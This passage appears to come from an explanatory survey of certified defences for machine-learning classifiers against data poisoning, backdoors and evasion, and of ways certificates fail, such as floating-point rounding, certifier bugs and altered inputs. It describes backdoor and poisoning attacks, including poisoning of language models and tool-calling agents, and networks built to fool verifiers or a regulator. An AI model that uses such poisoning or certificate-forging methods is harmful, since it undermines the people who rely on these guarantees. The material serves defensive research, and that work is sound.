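where the weights α depend only on the images. Random flips turn this into a sum of independent random terms, and a standard result, the Chernoff inequality, limits the probability that the sum falls on the wrong side of the threshold. This limit can be extremely small. If it were 10⁻⁵⁰, the formula would certify 32 flips. The certificate is also deterministic, and computing it takes about as long as ordinary classification.

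A linear classifier works poorly on raw pixels, so for CIFAR-10 Rosenfeld and colleagues first trained a network to extract features from the images without using the labels. An attacker who only flips labels cannot affect this network. They certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 flips among 50,000 training labels. In telling dogs from fish, at most 23 flips were enough to change more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 flips.

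### Adding noise to the training images

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, applied Gaussian smoothing to the training images. They were concerned with backdoor attacks, in which the attacker adds a small pattern to some training images so that the trained model gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. Their method adds independent noise to every training image, trains a model on the result, repeats this up to 1,000 times, and takes a vote. The certified radius R is the one that Cohen and colleagues proved, but it now limits the combined change to all the training images:

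√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < R

Here δᵢ is the change to image i. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.64, as it was for a single test image, but it now limits the combined change to the whole training set. If an attacker adds the same pattern to 100 images, the certificate covers the attack only if the pattern's length is below 0.64/√100, or 0.064.

Levine and Feizi note that the largest certificate Weber and colleagues reported for 1s and 7s was an L2 distance of 2 pixels over all 13,007 training images. The certificate also assumes that the attacker does not change the labels.

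In later experiments, Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on 0.1% of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training images, with backdoor patterns of length 0.1. Their models correctly classified, with a certificate, 23% to 25% of the test images on which the backdoor had fooled an ordinary model.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, added a denoising step to defend against clean-label attacks, which make tiny changes to training images whose labels still look right. They added noise to the whole training set, cleaned it with a diffusion model, and then trained a classifier. They trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models this way, at 15 seconds each, and used the same vote and radius. Clean accuracy ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with the most. The distance still adds up over the whole training set, so a better denoiser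 does not remove the main limitation.

Training a single model on denoised data also worked well in practice. In one fine-tuning test, it reduced an attack's success rate from 100% to 4% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. But the certificate applies only to the vote among models, so a single model has no guarantee.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

For test images, Levine and Feizi had improved on random replacement by hiding most of the pixels. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) does the same with training samples, since each of its models sees only a small part of the training set. It works as follows:

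1. A hash function assigns each training sample to one of k partitions.
2. A separate model is trained on each partition.
3. All k models classify the test input, and the label with the most votes wins. If labels tie, the one with the lowest number wins.

A hash function is a fixed rule that computes a number from the sample alone. Levine and Feizi added up an image's pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k. With a hash, adding or removing a sample changes only one partition, and so at most one vote. If the rule depended on an image's position in the file instead, inserting one image at the start could move all the others to new partitions.

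The most harmful change moves a vote from the leading label to a rival, which narrows the lead by 2. The certificate is therefore half the lead, rounded down, after an adjustment for ties. If the leading label c has n_c votes, the number of insertions and deletions it is certain to survive is the smallest value, over all rivals c′, of

⌊(n_c − n_c′ − t)/2⌋

where t is 1 if c′ would win a tie with c and 0 otherwise.

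Suppose 250 models classify an image, with 140 votes for label 5, 60 for label 7, and fewer than 60 for every other label. After 40 changes the vote could be 100 to 100, and label 5 would still win because ties go to the lower-numbered label, so the certificate is 40. If the 60 votes had gone to label 3 instead of label 7, label 3 would win the tie, so the certificate would be 39.

Replacing a training image counts as two changes because the original and the new version may fall in different partitions, so two votes can change. A certificate of 40 therefore covers 40 insertions, 40 deletions, or 20 replacements.

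DPA's certificates are deterministic because it counts all k votes. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the images in each partition and fixed the random seeds. As with evasion, a certificate computed from already poisoned data also covers the clean data: both training sets give the same prediction if they differ by no more than the certified number of changes.

### How much poisoned data DPA can withstand

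If an attacker can only change labels, a semi-supervised version (SS-DPA) does better. The images are trustworthy, so every model can use features learned from all the images, without their labels, and SS-DPA divides only the labels among the partitions. It assigns images to partitions without using their labels, so a flipped label can change only one vote.

The table shows the largest number of changes to the training data against which at least half of the test images are correctly classified and certified. The changes are insertions or deletions for DPA and label flips for SS-DPA. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

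| Dataset | Method | Partitions | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DPA | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | DPA | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | DPA | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | DPA | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | DPA | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| MNIST | SS-DPA | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
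| CIFAR-10 | SS-DPA | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| GTSRB | SS-DPA | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

No certificate can exceed k/2, so a large certificate needs many partitions, which leaves fewer images for each model. On MNIST, models trained on about 20 digits each were right only half the time, but 3,000 of them together were right on 93.4% of test images. Colour photographs are harder to learn from few examples. With 250 partitions of CIFAR-10, each model had about 200 images, and the median certificate was smaller than with 50 partitions.

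The CIFAR-10 certificate of 9 inserted or deleted images covers less than 0.02% of the 50,000 training images. It allows four replaced images, because each replacement counts as one deletion and one insertion. SS-DPA's certificate of 392 label flips is much larger because its models learn most of what they need from the unlabelled images, which the attacker cannot change.

### Getting larger certificates from the same votes

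DPA assumes the worst case, in which every changed sample moves a vote from the leading label to the runner-up. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) makes this case less likely by training several models on each sample. Finite aggregation splits the data into kd small parts and trains kd models. Each part goes to d models, and each model trains on d parts, which together hold as much data as a DPA model uses.

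A changed sample now affects d known models, and any that already vote for the runner-up cannot narrow the lead further. With k = 50 and d = 3, for example, each sample affects three of the 150 models. If two of the three vote for the leader and one for the runner-up, changing the sample can narrow the lead by at most 4 votes out of 150, or 2.7%. In DPA, a changed sample can narrow the lead by 2 votes out of 50, or 4%. Wang and colleagues compute the certificate by assuming that the attacker picks the samples with the largest possible effects.

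This raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, without lowering clean accuracy, but it requires d times as many models.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting, in which every model votes for whichever of the top two labels from the first round it scores higher. A plurality vote ignores this preference in models that chose neither label.

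Suppose 11 models give 5 votes to cat, 4 to dog, 1 to bird and 1 to horse. Under DPA, if one model switches from cat to dog, dog wins 5 to 4. If the bird and horse models both prefer cat to dog, cat wins the second round 7 to 4, and the same switch still leaves cat ahead 6 to 5.

The certificate is harder to compute because the attacker has more options. For example, the attacker can eliminate the leader in the first round, or take votes from the runner-up so that a more dangerous rival reaches the final. Rezaei and colleagues calculate the fewest changes each option requires and use the smallest number. Adding a run-off to finite aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. In some cases, a run-off with DPA's original partitions beat finite aggregation with about one thirty-second of the training. Run-offs can slightly lower clean accuracy.

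### Measuring how many changes each model can take

Finite aggregation and run-offs still assume that a single poisoned sample can change a model's vote to any label. This may be reasonable for a model trained on 20 images, but it is very pessimistic for one trained on 5,000. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many label flips it takes to switch each model to each rival label, then finds the fewest flips that would overturn the ensemble's vote.

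For example, suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and the leader wins ties. An attacker has to switch four models to overturn the vote, so DPA certifies 3 flips. If switching each model takes at least 50 flips, overturning the vote takes at least 200, and the certificate rises to 199.

These numbers come from a theoretical result that very wide networks behave like simpler models called kernel methods. In the simplest case, with two classes, the prediction depends on a sum of the training labels, each with a fixed weight set by how similar its image is to the test image. The attacker's best plan is to flip the most influential labels first, so counting flips in that order until the prediction changes gives the exact minimum needed to change it.

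On CIFAR-10, this method certified a median of 219 flips with ten partitions, compared with 173 for 1,000 partitions of the same kind of model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that heavy partitioning may be unnecessary. But Levine and Feizi had certified 392 flips with 1,000 partitions and the same pretrained features, so the advantage of using few partitions depends on the base model.

A single unpartitioned model still had useful certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, twice the most that DPA can certify with 1,000 partitions. These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For networks of finite width, they are approximations that improve as the width grows. The CIFAR-10 network had a single hidden layer with no non-linear activation.

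### Following the weights through training

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) certifies one ordinary network by applying bound propagation to training itself. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps an interval for every weight that contains all the values the weight could have under any permitted attack. At each training step, the method bounds the gradient for every sample over these intervals, assumes the attacker has poisoned the n samples with the worst effect, and widens the intervals accordingly. A prediction is certified if the correct label has the highest score for every combination of weights in the final intervals.

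This usually takes less than twice as long as normal training, but the intervals grow quickly. Suppose a batch has 100 samples, the learning rate is 0.1, and each sample's gradient for every weight is limited to the range −1 to 1. Replacing one sample can then shift a weight by up to 0.1 × 2/100 = 0.002 in one step. Over 1,000 steps, these shifts could total 2, not counting the effect of earlier shifts on later gradients. The method also assumes the worst case for every weight at once, which no real attack could achieve. It therefore works best with large batches and short training runs, such as fine-tuning the last layers of a network.

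Sosnin and colleagues compared the method with DPA on MNIST label flips and found no setting in which it did better, although DPA needed 3,000 models. They also count poisoned samples per batch, not over the whole training set. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the framework to differential privacy and to unlearning, the removal of a sample's influence from a trained model.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives a sound and complete method for standard training, so exact answers are possible in principle. But Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that finding the exact number of label changes required for an attack is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, and they compute lower and upper bounds instead. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that an earlier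 exact method based on integer programming was practical only for a few hundred training points.

### Graphs and language models

Partitioning also works for data other than images, as long as changing one item cannot move the others to new partitions. This is harder to ensure in a graph, because the items are connected. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) assigns each connection to a partition using only the features of the two nodes it joins. If those features are trustworthy, adding or removing a connection affects only one model.

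*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certificates to models that write text, including agents that call software tools. It certifies the validity of tool calls when an attacker has poisoned 0.5% of the training data. In tests with practical backdoor attacks, which exceeded the certified limits, partitioning and voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

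## How do evasion and poisoning guarantees compare, and can one defence give both?

Certificates against evasion and against poisoning both bound how much an attacker must change to alter one prediction. They differ in what the attacker can change and in how much work the proof takes.

| | Certificate against evasion | Certificate against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The test input | The training data |
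| What stays fixed | The trained model | The test input and the training procedure |
| Unit of distance | L2 length, or number of entries | Samples inserted or deleted, labels flipped, or L2 length over the whole training set |
| Work for each vote | Running a trained network again | Training another model |
| Deterministic methods | Bound propagation, Lipschitz networks, Box-NN | DPA, label smoothing with a linear classifier |
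| Probabilistic methods | Gaussian smoothing, randomized ablation | Votes among models trained on noisy images |

An evasion attack targets a trained model, whereas poisoning may influence every parameter and every later prediction, as *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* points out. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) explain in *FullCert* that training is harder to certify because the attacker can change many samples at once and the proof has to follow many forward and backward passes instead of a single forward pass.

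Random sampling is also more of a burden in training than at test time. Gaussian smoothing gives each test image its own limit on the probability of failure. A poisoning defence that relies on sampling would need to train thousands of new models per image to do the same, as Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni note in *PECAN* (2023). The defender can instead reuse the models by dividing one failure probability among a fixed number of predictions. Dividing 0.1% among 10,000 predictions leaves one in ten million for each. With 1,000 models that all agree, this lowers the largest possible radius from about 2.5σ to 2.1σ, and the defender has to train new models after 10,000 predictions. DPA has no sampling error, so the defender can reuse its models for any number of predictions.

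### Why a radius of 0.5 and a tolerance of nine samples cannot be ranked

One classifier's certified L2 radius of 0.5 can't be compared by size with another's tolerance of nine inserted or deleted training images, DPA's median on CIFAR-10, because the radius depends on the pixel scale. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same radius would be 127.5, but the number of images would not change.

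There is also no general rule for how much of one guarantee is worth a given amount of the other, because the difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker can access. Someone who can put a sticker on a road sign may have no way to alter the training data, while someone who can upload ten pictures to a website that a company scrapes may have no way to alter the images the finished classifier receives.

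Poisoning tolerances for the same type of change can at least be compared as shares of the training set. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against just over 500 insertions or deletions among 60,000 training images, or 0.83%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figure was nine among 50,000, or 0.018%, which is about 46 times smaller.

These shares don't carry over to larger datasets. A DPA certificate can't exceed half the number of models, so 50 models tolerate at most 25 changes whether they learn from 50,000 images or 50 million.

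### Neither guarantee implies the other

A certificate against evasion applies to the trained model, even if an attacker influenced the training. For example, a classifier might place its decision boundary midway between the average "minus" sample and the average "plus" sample. If the minus samples are all at 0 and the three plus samples are all at 4, the boundary is at 2. A test input at 1 correctly gets the label "minus", with a certified distance of 1.

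An attacker now adds one sample at −6 with the label "plus". This moves the average of the plus samples to 1.5 and the boundary to 0.75. The classifier now wrongly labels the same input "plus", and its certified distance of 0.25 is still valid because the input is that far from the new boundary.

DPA's certificate has the opposite gap, because it assumes nobody has altered the test input. Fifty models trained on separate clean partitions may all agree on an image, which certifies the prediction against about 25 poisoned training samples. But the models all learned the same task and may share a weakness, so one small change to the image could switch all 50 votes.

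Holding both certificates isn't enough against a backdoor attack, which changes both the training data and the test input. Suppose a prediction changes only if the training set contains the attacker's sample and the test image contains the attacker's pixel. A defender could certify the prediction against any change to the image alone and any change to the training data alone, yet the sample and pixel together would alter it. Zhang and colleagues used known backdoor attacks to defeat certified defences of both kinds without contradicting the defences' certificates.

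In practice, a defender computes the evasion certificate on the deployed model, poisoned or not, which gives some protection against backdoors. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that some backdoor triggers work like a small adversarial change that succeeds on any image. If such a trigger is smaller than the deployed model's certified radius at a clean image, adding it can't change the prediction. The certificate doesn't help against triggers that are objects or features in the scene, or that are small only under a different measure of distance.

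### Poisoning that shrinks the certified radius

In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) poisoned the training data of smoothed classifiers to make their certified radii smaller.

Poisoning designed for ordinary training hardly affected these classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it cut accuracy on the target class from 92.7% to 0.4% when the victim trained normally, but only from 88.8% to 88.4% when the victim trained on noisy images. Mehra and colleagues therefore built the victim's training method into the attack. They looked for small changes to the training images that would minimise one class's average certified radius after the victim trained on the altered images. They replaced the vote counts with the average probability of each label to get a usable gradient.

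The attacker could alter only training images from the target class, by at most 0.1 per pixel on MNIST or 0.03 on CIFAR-10, and could not change labels. The table gives averages over five classifiers trained from scratch, with σ = 0.25, for 500 unaltered test images of the target class (the digit 8 for MNIST, ships for CIFAR-10). MACER trains the base classifier to enlarge the certified radius directly.

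| Dataset | Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Correct and certified, clean data | Correct and certified, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.33 | 98.9% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.52 | 0.06 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | MACER | 0.59 | 0.38 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attacks on the smoothed classifier | 0.50 | 0.27 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

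The average counts a misclassified image as having a radius of zero, so part of the drop reflects lost accuracy. But the average radius also fell, from about 0.61 to 0.22, among the CIFAR-10 images that the noise-trained classifiers still got right. Across all the noise levels and training methods in the main experiments, the attack reduced the average radius by 25% to 89%. Poisoned data designed for Gaussian noise training also worked well against the other two methods.

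The smaller certificates were still correct, because a certificate applies only to the classifier that the victim trained. The poisoning attack moved that classifier's decision boundary closer to the test images. On CIFAR-10, a PGD attack needed an average L2 change of 1.75 to fool the smoothed classifier trained on clean data, but only 0.13 after poisoning.

The study shows that a model trained on data from an untrusted source may not reach the certified accuracy measured after training on clean data. It also gave the attacker a great deal of access. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of ships, a tenth of the training set, while DPA's median certificate covers nine images.

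### Dividing the features among the models

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) presents feature partition aggregation (FPA), which covers both training and test changes with a single vote. FPA divides the features among its models, whereas DPA divides the training samples. Each FPA model is trained on all the samples and their labels, but uses only its own set of features, both in training and at test time. Since no two models share a feature, a changed feature can affect only one vote, whether the attacker changes it in the training data, the test input or both.

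For an image, a feature is one pixel position, including all its colour values. With 60 models, each uses 13 or 14 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. Because each changed pixel can change at most one vote, the certificate is half the lead, rounded down after the adjustment for ties, as in DPA. If 40 models vote for label 5, 12 for label 7, and the rest for other labels, the lead is 28 and the certificate is 14 pixels.

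The prediction holds if the attacker changes no more distinct features, across all the training data and the test input combined, than the certificate allows. In the example, the attacker could rewrite the same 14 pixels in all 60,000 training images and in the test image. Changing 14 pixels in training and a different 14 at test time would count as 28. The certificate is deterministic, like DPA's.

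Hammoudeh and Lowd compared FPA with Jia and colleagues' version of randomized ablation, whose guarantee covers only test-time changes. They used images and two tabular datasets, Weather and Ames. The task in Weather is to predict a temperature to within 3°C, and in Ames it is to predict a house price to within 15%.

| Dataset | Features | FPA: median certificate | FPA: accuracy | Ablation: median certificate | Ablation: accuracy |
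|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 13 | 62.4% | 10 | 64.7% |
| MNIST | 784 | 12 | 87.2% | 10 | 93.1% |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 76.1% | 1 | 75.2% |
| Ames | 352 | 3 | 65.5% | 1 | 67.2% |

FPA's larger certificates came with lower accuracy on three of the four datasets. But when Hammoudeh and Lowd set FPA to match ablation's median certificate of 10 pixels, FPA was more accurate than ablation on both image datasets, with 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and 96.1% on MNIST. FPA certified a CIFAR-10 image in 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for ablation, because it runs 115 small models once each instead of one model 100,000 times. Training those 115 models took about ten times as long as training the single ablation model.

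FPA suits data whose columns come from different sources, such as a network of sensors. An attacker who controls one sensor can falsify its column in every training sample. DPA offers no guarantee against this attack because the poisoning rate is 100%, but under FPA it counts as a change to one feature.

FPA is poorly suited to other attacks. Replacing one whole training image can change every pixel position and therefore every vote, although DPA counts this as only two changes. Small triggers are also a problem if they appear in different places in different images, because FPA counts every position they cover across the training set. Zhang and colleagues object that FPA can't handle such attacks. FPA's main guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't change the training labels.

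Dividing the features also loses information. If two features are informative only together and go to different models, no model can use them. For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd reduced this loss by giving each model pixels spread evenly across the picture, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points over random assignment. If the attacker can change only a 5-by-5 square of the test image, FPA certifies 41.0% of CIFAR-10 images, while Levine and Feizi's patch defence certifies about 58%.

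### Certifying the training data and the test input together

PECAN divides the training data as DPA does and adds an evasion certificate for each model. At test time, a model abstains if PECAN can't certify its prediction against the permitted triggers. A trigger might switch an abstaining model to any label, so PECAN assumes that model's vote goes to the runner-up.

Suppose 70 of 100 models certify label A, 10 certify label B and 20 abstain. The certified lead is 70 − 10 − 20 = 40, and each inserted or deleted training sample can reduce it by 2. If A wins ties, the prediction remains A after up to 20 such changes combined with any permitted trigger. The certificate is deterministic if the individual evasion certificates are.

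Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests with real backdoor attacks, PECAN reduced the average success rate of one attack from 90.2% to 0.7% and that of another, which disguises malware as harmless software, from 66.4% to 2.2%. PECAN computed certificates in seconds, whereas their earlier method, *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022), took hours. BagFlip is probabilistic. It trains many models on random subsets of the data, randomly replaces feature values in both the training samples and the test input, and takes a vote among the models.

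FullCert certifies one ordinary network instead of a vote. Like the method of Sosnin and colleagues, it tracks an interval for each weight through training, but it allows a small change to every pixel of every training image. It then runs the altered test image through all the possible networks at once. The intervals grow with each training step, because subtracting one interval from another adds their widths. For example, subtracting a gradient step between 0.1 and 0.2 from a weight between 1.0 and 1.1 gives a weight between 0.8 and 1.0, a range twice as wide.

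This limits FullCert to tiny changes. With changes of at most 0.0001 per pixel, it certified about 60% of test images when telling handwritten 1s from 7s, a task where guessing gives 50%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is a fortieth of one brightness level. Lorenz and colleagues also compared FullCert with BagFlip, which covers large changes to a few features or labels. Each method worked against its own type of change but gave no guarantee against the other.

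*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest joint certificate. It uses results from differential privacy to combine different kinds of randomness in one proof. One version adds Gaussian noise to DPA. Each vote comes from running one of the N models, chosen at random, on a noisy copy of the test image.

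If the attacker inserts or deletes R training samples, at most R models change. In the worst case, those models had always voted for the leading label A, so all the wrong votes came from the others. The unaffected models make up a share q = 1 − R/N of the total, so A had a share of 1 − (1 − pA)/q of their votes. Moving the test image by r then reduces this share as in ordinary Gaussian smoothing. Over all N models, A keeps at least

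q · Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − pA)/q) − r/σ)

of the votes, and the prediction holds if this is more than half. With 100 models, σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the formula gives these limits:

| Training samples inserted or deleted | Certified L2 radius for the test image |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0 |

For this one prediction, then, the defender can calculate how much the certified distance shrinks as the guarantee covers more poisoned samples. The defender trains the 100 models once, since only the choice of model and the noise in the test image vary from vote to vote.

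Another version uses DP-SGD, a private training method that picks a random batch at each step, limits the influence of each sample, and adds noise to the update. Because this makes training itself random, estimating the vote requires training many models. Saxena and colleagues tested both versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Their certificates cover poisoning of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training data, but not of the ImageNet data.

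## When is a certificate wrong, and what does a correct one leave unprotected?

Sampling error can make smoothing certificates false, but only with a small stated probability. Rounding and programming errors can also make certificates false, and the stated probability doesn't cover them.

The proofs behind certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has. Rounding can distort both the radius the certifier computes and the scores the network computes.

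### Rounding in the certifier

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that a computed radius can be slightly larger than the true distance to the decision boundary. They moved an input by the computed radius along the shortest path to the boundary, then tried many neighbouring floating-point values. This broke the certificates of more than half of their random linear classifiers, up to 23% of those for linear classifiers on MNIST, and up to 15% of those for an MNIST neural network. These figures rely on floating-point measurements of the change to each input, which can make the change look too short. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on its length instead, the attack still succeeded, but less often.

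Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius isn't reliable, because the rounding error depends on the number of features and operations. Jin and colleagues could still break some certificates after subtracting 0.1. They propose interval arithmetic instead, which replaces each number with a lower limit, rounded down, and an upper limit, rounded up. The certifier then reports the lower limit of the radius.

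Rounding causes a different problem for smoothing, whose proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, found that the last digits of a noisy copy can reveal which input it came from. Their example is a classifier that subtracts 210/255 from a number, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals the original number and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it always returns 1. In floating point, it returns 1 for almost all noisy copies of 210/255 but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 1.26 at 210/255, but its answer is different at 0, which is 0.82 away.

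Voráček and Hein extended this trick to a two-class version of CIFAR-10. On 1,000 test images, their classifier had a certified accuracy of 100% at an L2 radius of 3, although every image had an adversarial example within distance 1. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a classifier, but a company that knew the test images could build one to deceive a regulator. Voráček and Hein also give a smoothing procedure that remains valid in floating point and needs only a source of fair coin flips. For images with a fixed set of pixel values, it is about as fast as the standard procedure, and it gave very similar certificates for the ordinary classifiers they tested.

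### A certifier that approved tied scores

Some false certificates come from mistakes in the code. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three flaws in the program that Leino and colleagues published for their Lipschitz networks.

When the program calculates the score of the "cannot certify" output, it should leave out only the predicted class, but it left out every class whose score equalled the top score. If all the scores were equal, no rival classes remained, and the program certified the prediction at any radius. But such an input lies on the decision boundary, so its true radius is 0. Tobler and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to the network could find such inputs by gradient descent, and did so for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

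A second flaw made some Lipschitz constants too small. While estimating a layer's spectral norm, the program repeatedly divided a vector by its length, adding 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. For layers with very small weights, this addition distorted the estimate. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which left its behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. The third flaw came from rounding. If the weights were small enough, the program calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified everything.

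Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its specification. Their specification requires that if the certifier approves an output, every input within the stated L2 distance gets the same label. Code that approved tied scores would fail this check. The certifier also uses exact fractions to avoid floating-point rounding.

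Gram iteration estimates a matrix's spectral norm by approaching the true value from above. Suppose a matrix stretches vectors by a factor of 2 in one direction and 1 in the perpendicular direction, so its spectral norm is 2. The square root of the sum of its squared entries is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, which is an overestimate. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose squares the two factors, giving 4 and 1. The same calculation now gives √17, and taking the square root again to undo the squaring gives about 2.03. Another round gives about 2.001. Stopping early overestimates the norm, which can only make the certified radius too small.

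On MNIST, the new certifier approved 95.74% of the network's outputs at a radius of 0.3, only 0.02 percentage points fewer than the flawed program. Calculating the Lipschitz constants took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, and each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and the CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 57.7%.

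### Rounding in the deployed network

The Dafny proof treats the network as a function of real numbers, but a deployed network runs in floating point. Murray, who worked on the Dafny certifier, tested whether rounding errors produce false certificates. He found some, even though a Lipschitz bound usually understates the distance to the decision boundary, which leaves slack that can absorb these errors. For normally trained networks, the false certificates had radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, he found none for test images.

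An attacker who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and made the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in floating point the huge numbers leave too few digits to store the useful signal accurately. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within that distance that the network labelled differently. The same manipulation produced false certificates for at least 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images.

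A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve this, because rounding may shift a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead bounds the rounding error at every input within the radius and requires the margin to exceed this bound as well. On MNIST, this reduced the share of certified outputs only from 95.7% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, or to 33.0% when he tightened the bound with measurements from a more precise run of the network.

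The order of operations also affects the result, and it can vary between computers and even between runs, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In double precision, a more accurate format, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 equals 1 without any rounding, so interval arithmetic gives exactly 1. A computer that calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ instead gets 0, which lies outside the interval. Szász and colleagues built networks that change their behaviour when they detect a particular order or precision, and these misled every verifier they tested. They conclude that verification must account for the hardware and software that will run the network. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible alternative, because its rounding errors are easier to limit.

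### A certificate does not show that an input is genuine

A correct certificate does not show whether an attacker has already altered the input. Take the linear classifier with the score 3a + 4b − 5, which labels the input (3, 4) "plus" with a certified radius of 4. If an attacker moves the input to (0, 0), a distance of 5, the guarantee no longer applies. The classifier labels the new input "minus" with a valid certified radius of 1, so a user who sees only the altered input gets a wrong label with a correct certificate.

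Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein showed that this also works on photographs in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020). Their attack makes smooth changes that are hard for people to notice but large in L2 distance, placing the altered image well inside the region of a wrong class. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for unaltered images. The altered images also had larger radii at the other three noise levels.

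The ImageNet results were weaker than the paper's description of them. At σ = 0.25, the average certified radius was almost the same for altered images (0.31) as for unaltered ones (0.30). At σ = 0.5 it was only 0.38 for altered images, compared with 0.61 for unaltered ones, and at σ = 1 it was 0.64, compared with 1.04. Altered ImageNet images could therefore get substantial certificates, but generally not larger ones than unaltered images.

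Wong and Kolter's detector has the same limitation, because a change larger than its radius can produce an image for which the detector certifies the wrong label.

### When the right answer changes inside the radius

A certified region can also be too large. If a small change turns an image of a 3 into a 5, the classifier should change its answer, but a certificate that covers the change guarantees that it won't.

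In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% against L∞ changes of up to 0.4. That limit is very large, since a limit of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image the same solid grey. The researchers altered digits within the 0.4 limit and asked 40 people to label the results. For 37 of 100 images altered by a program, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. One researcher altered another 50 by hand, and people agreed on a new label for 88% of them.

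The network gave the original label for 96% of the images that the program had altered, but its label matched the people's for only 63% of them and only 12% of the handmade images. The certificates were mathematically correct, but the certified accuracy of 87% depends on the assumption that the right label never changes within the radius.

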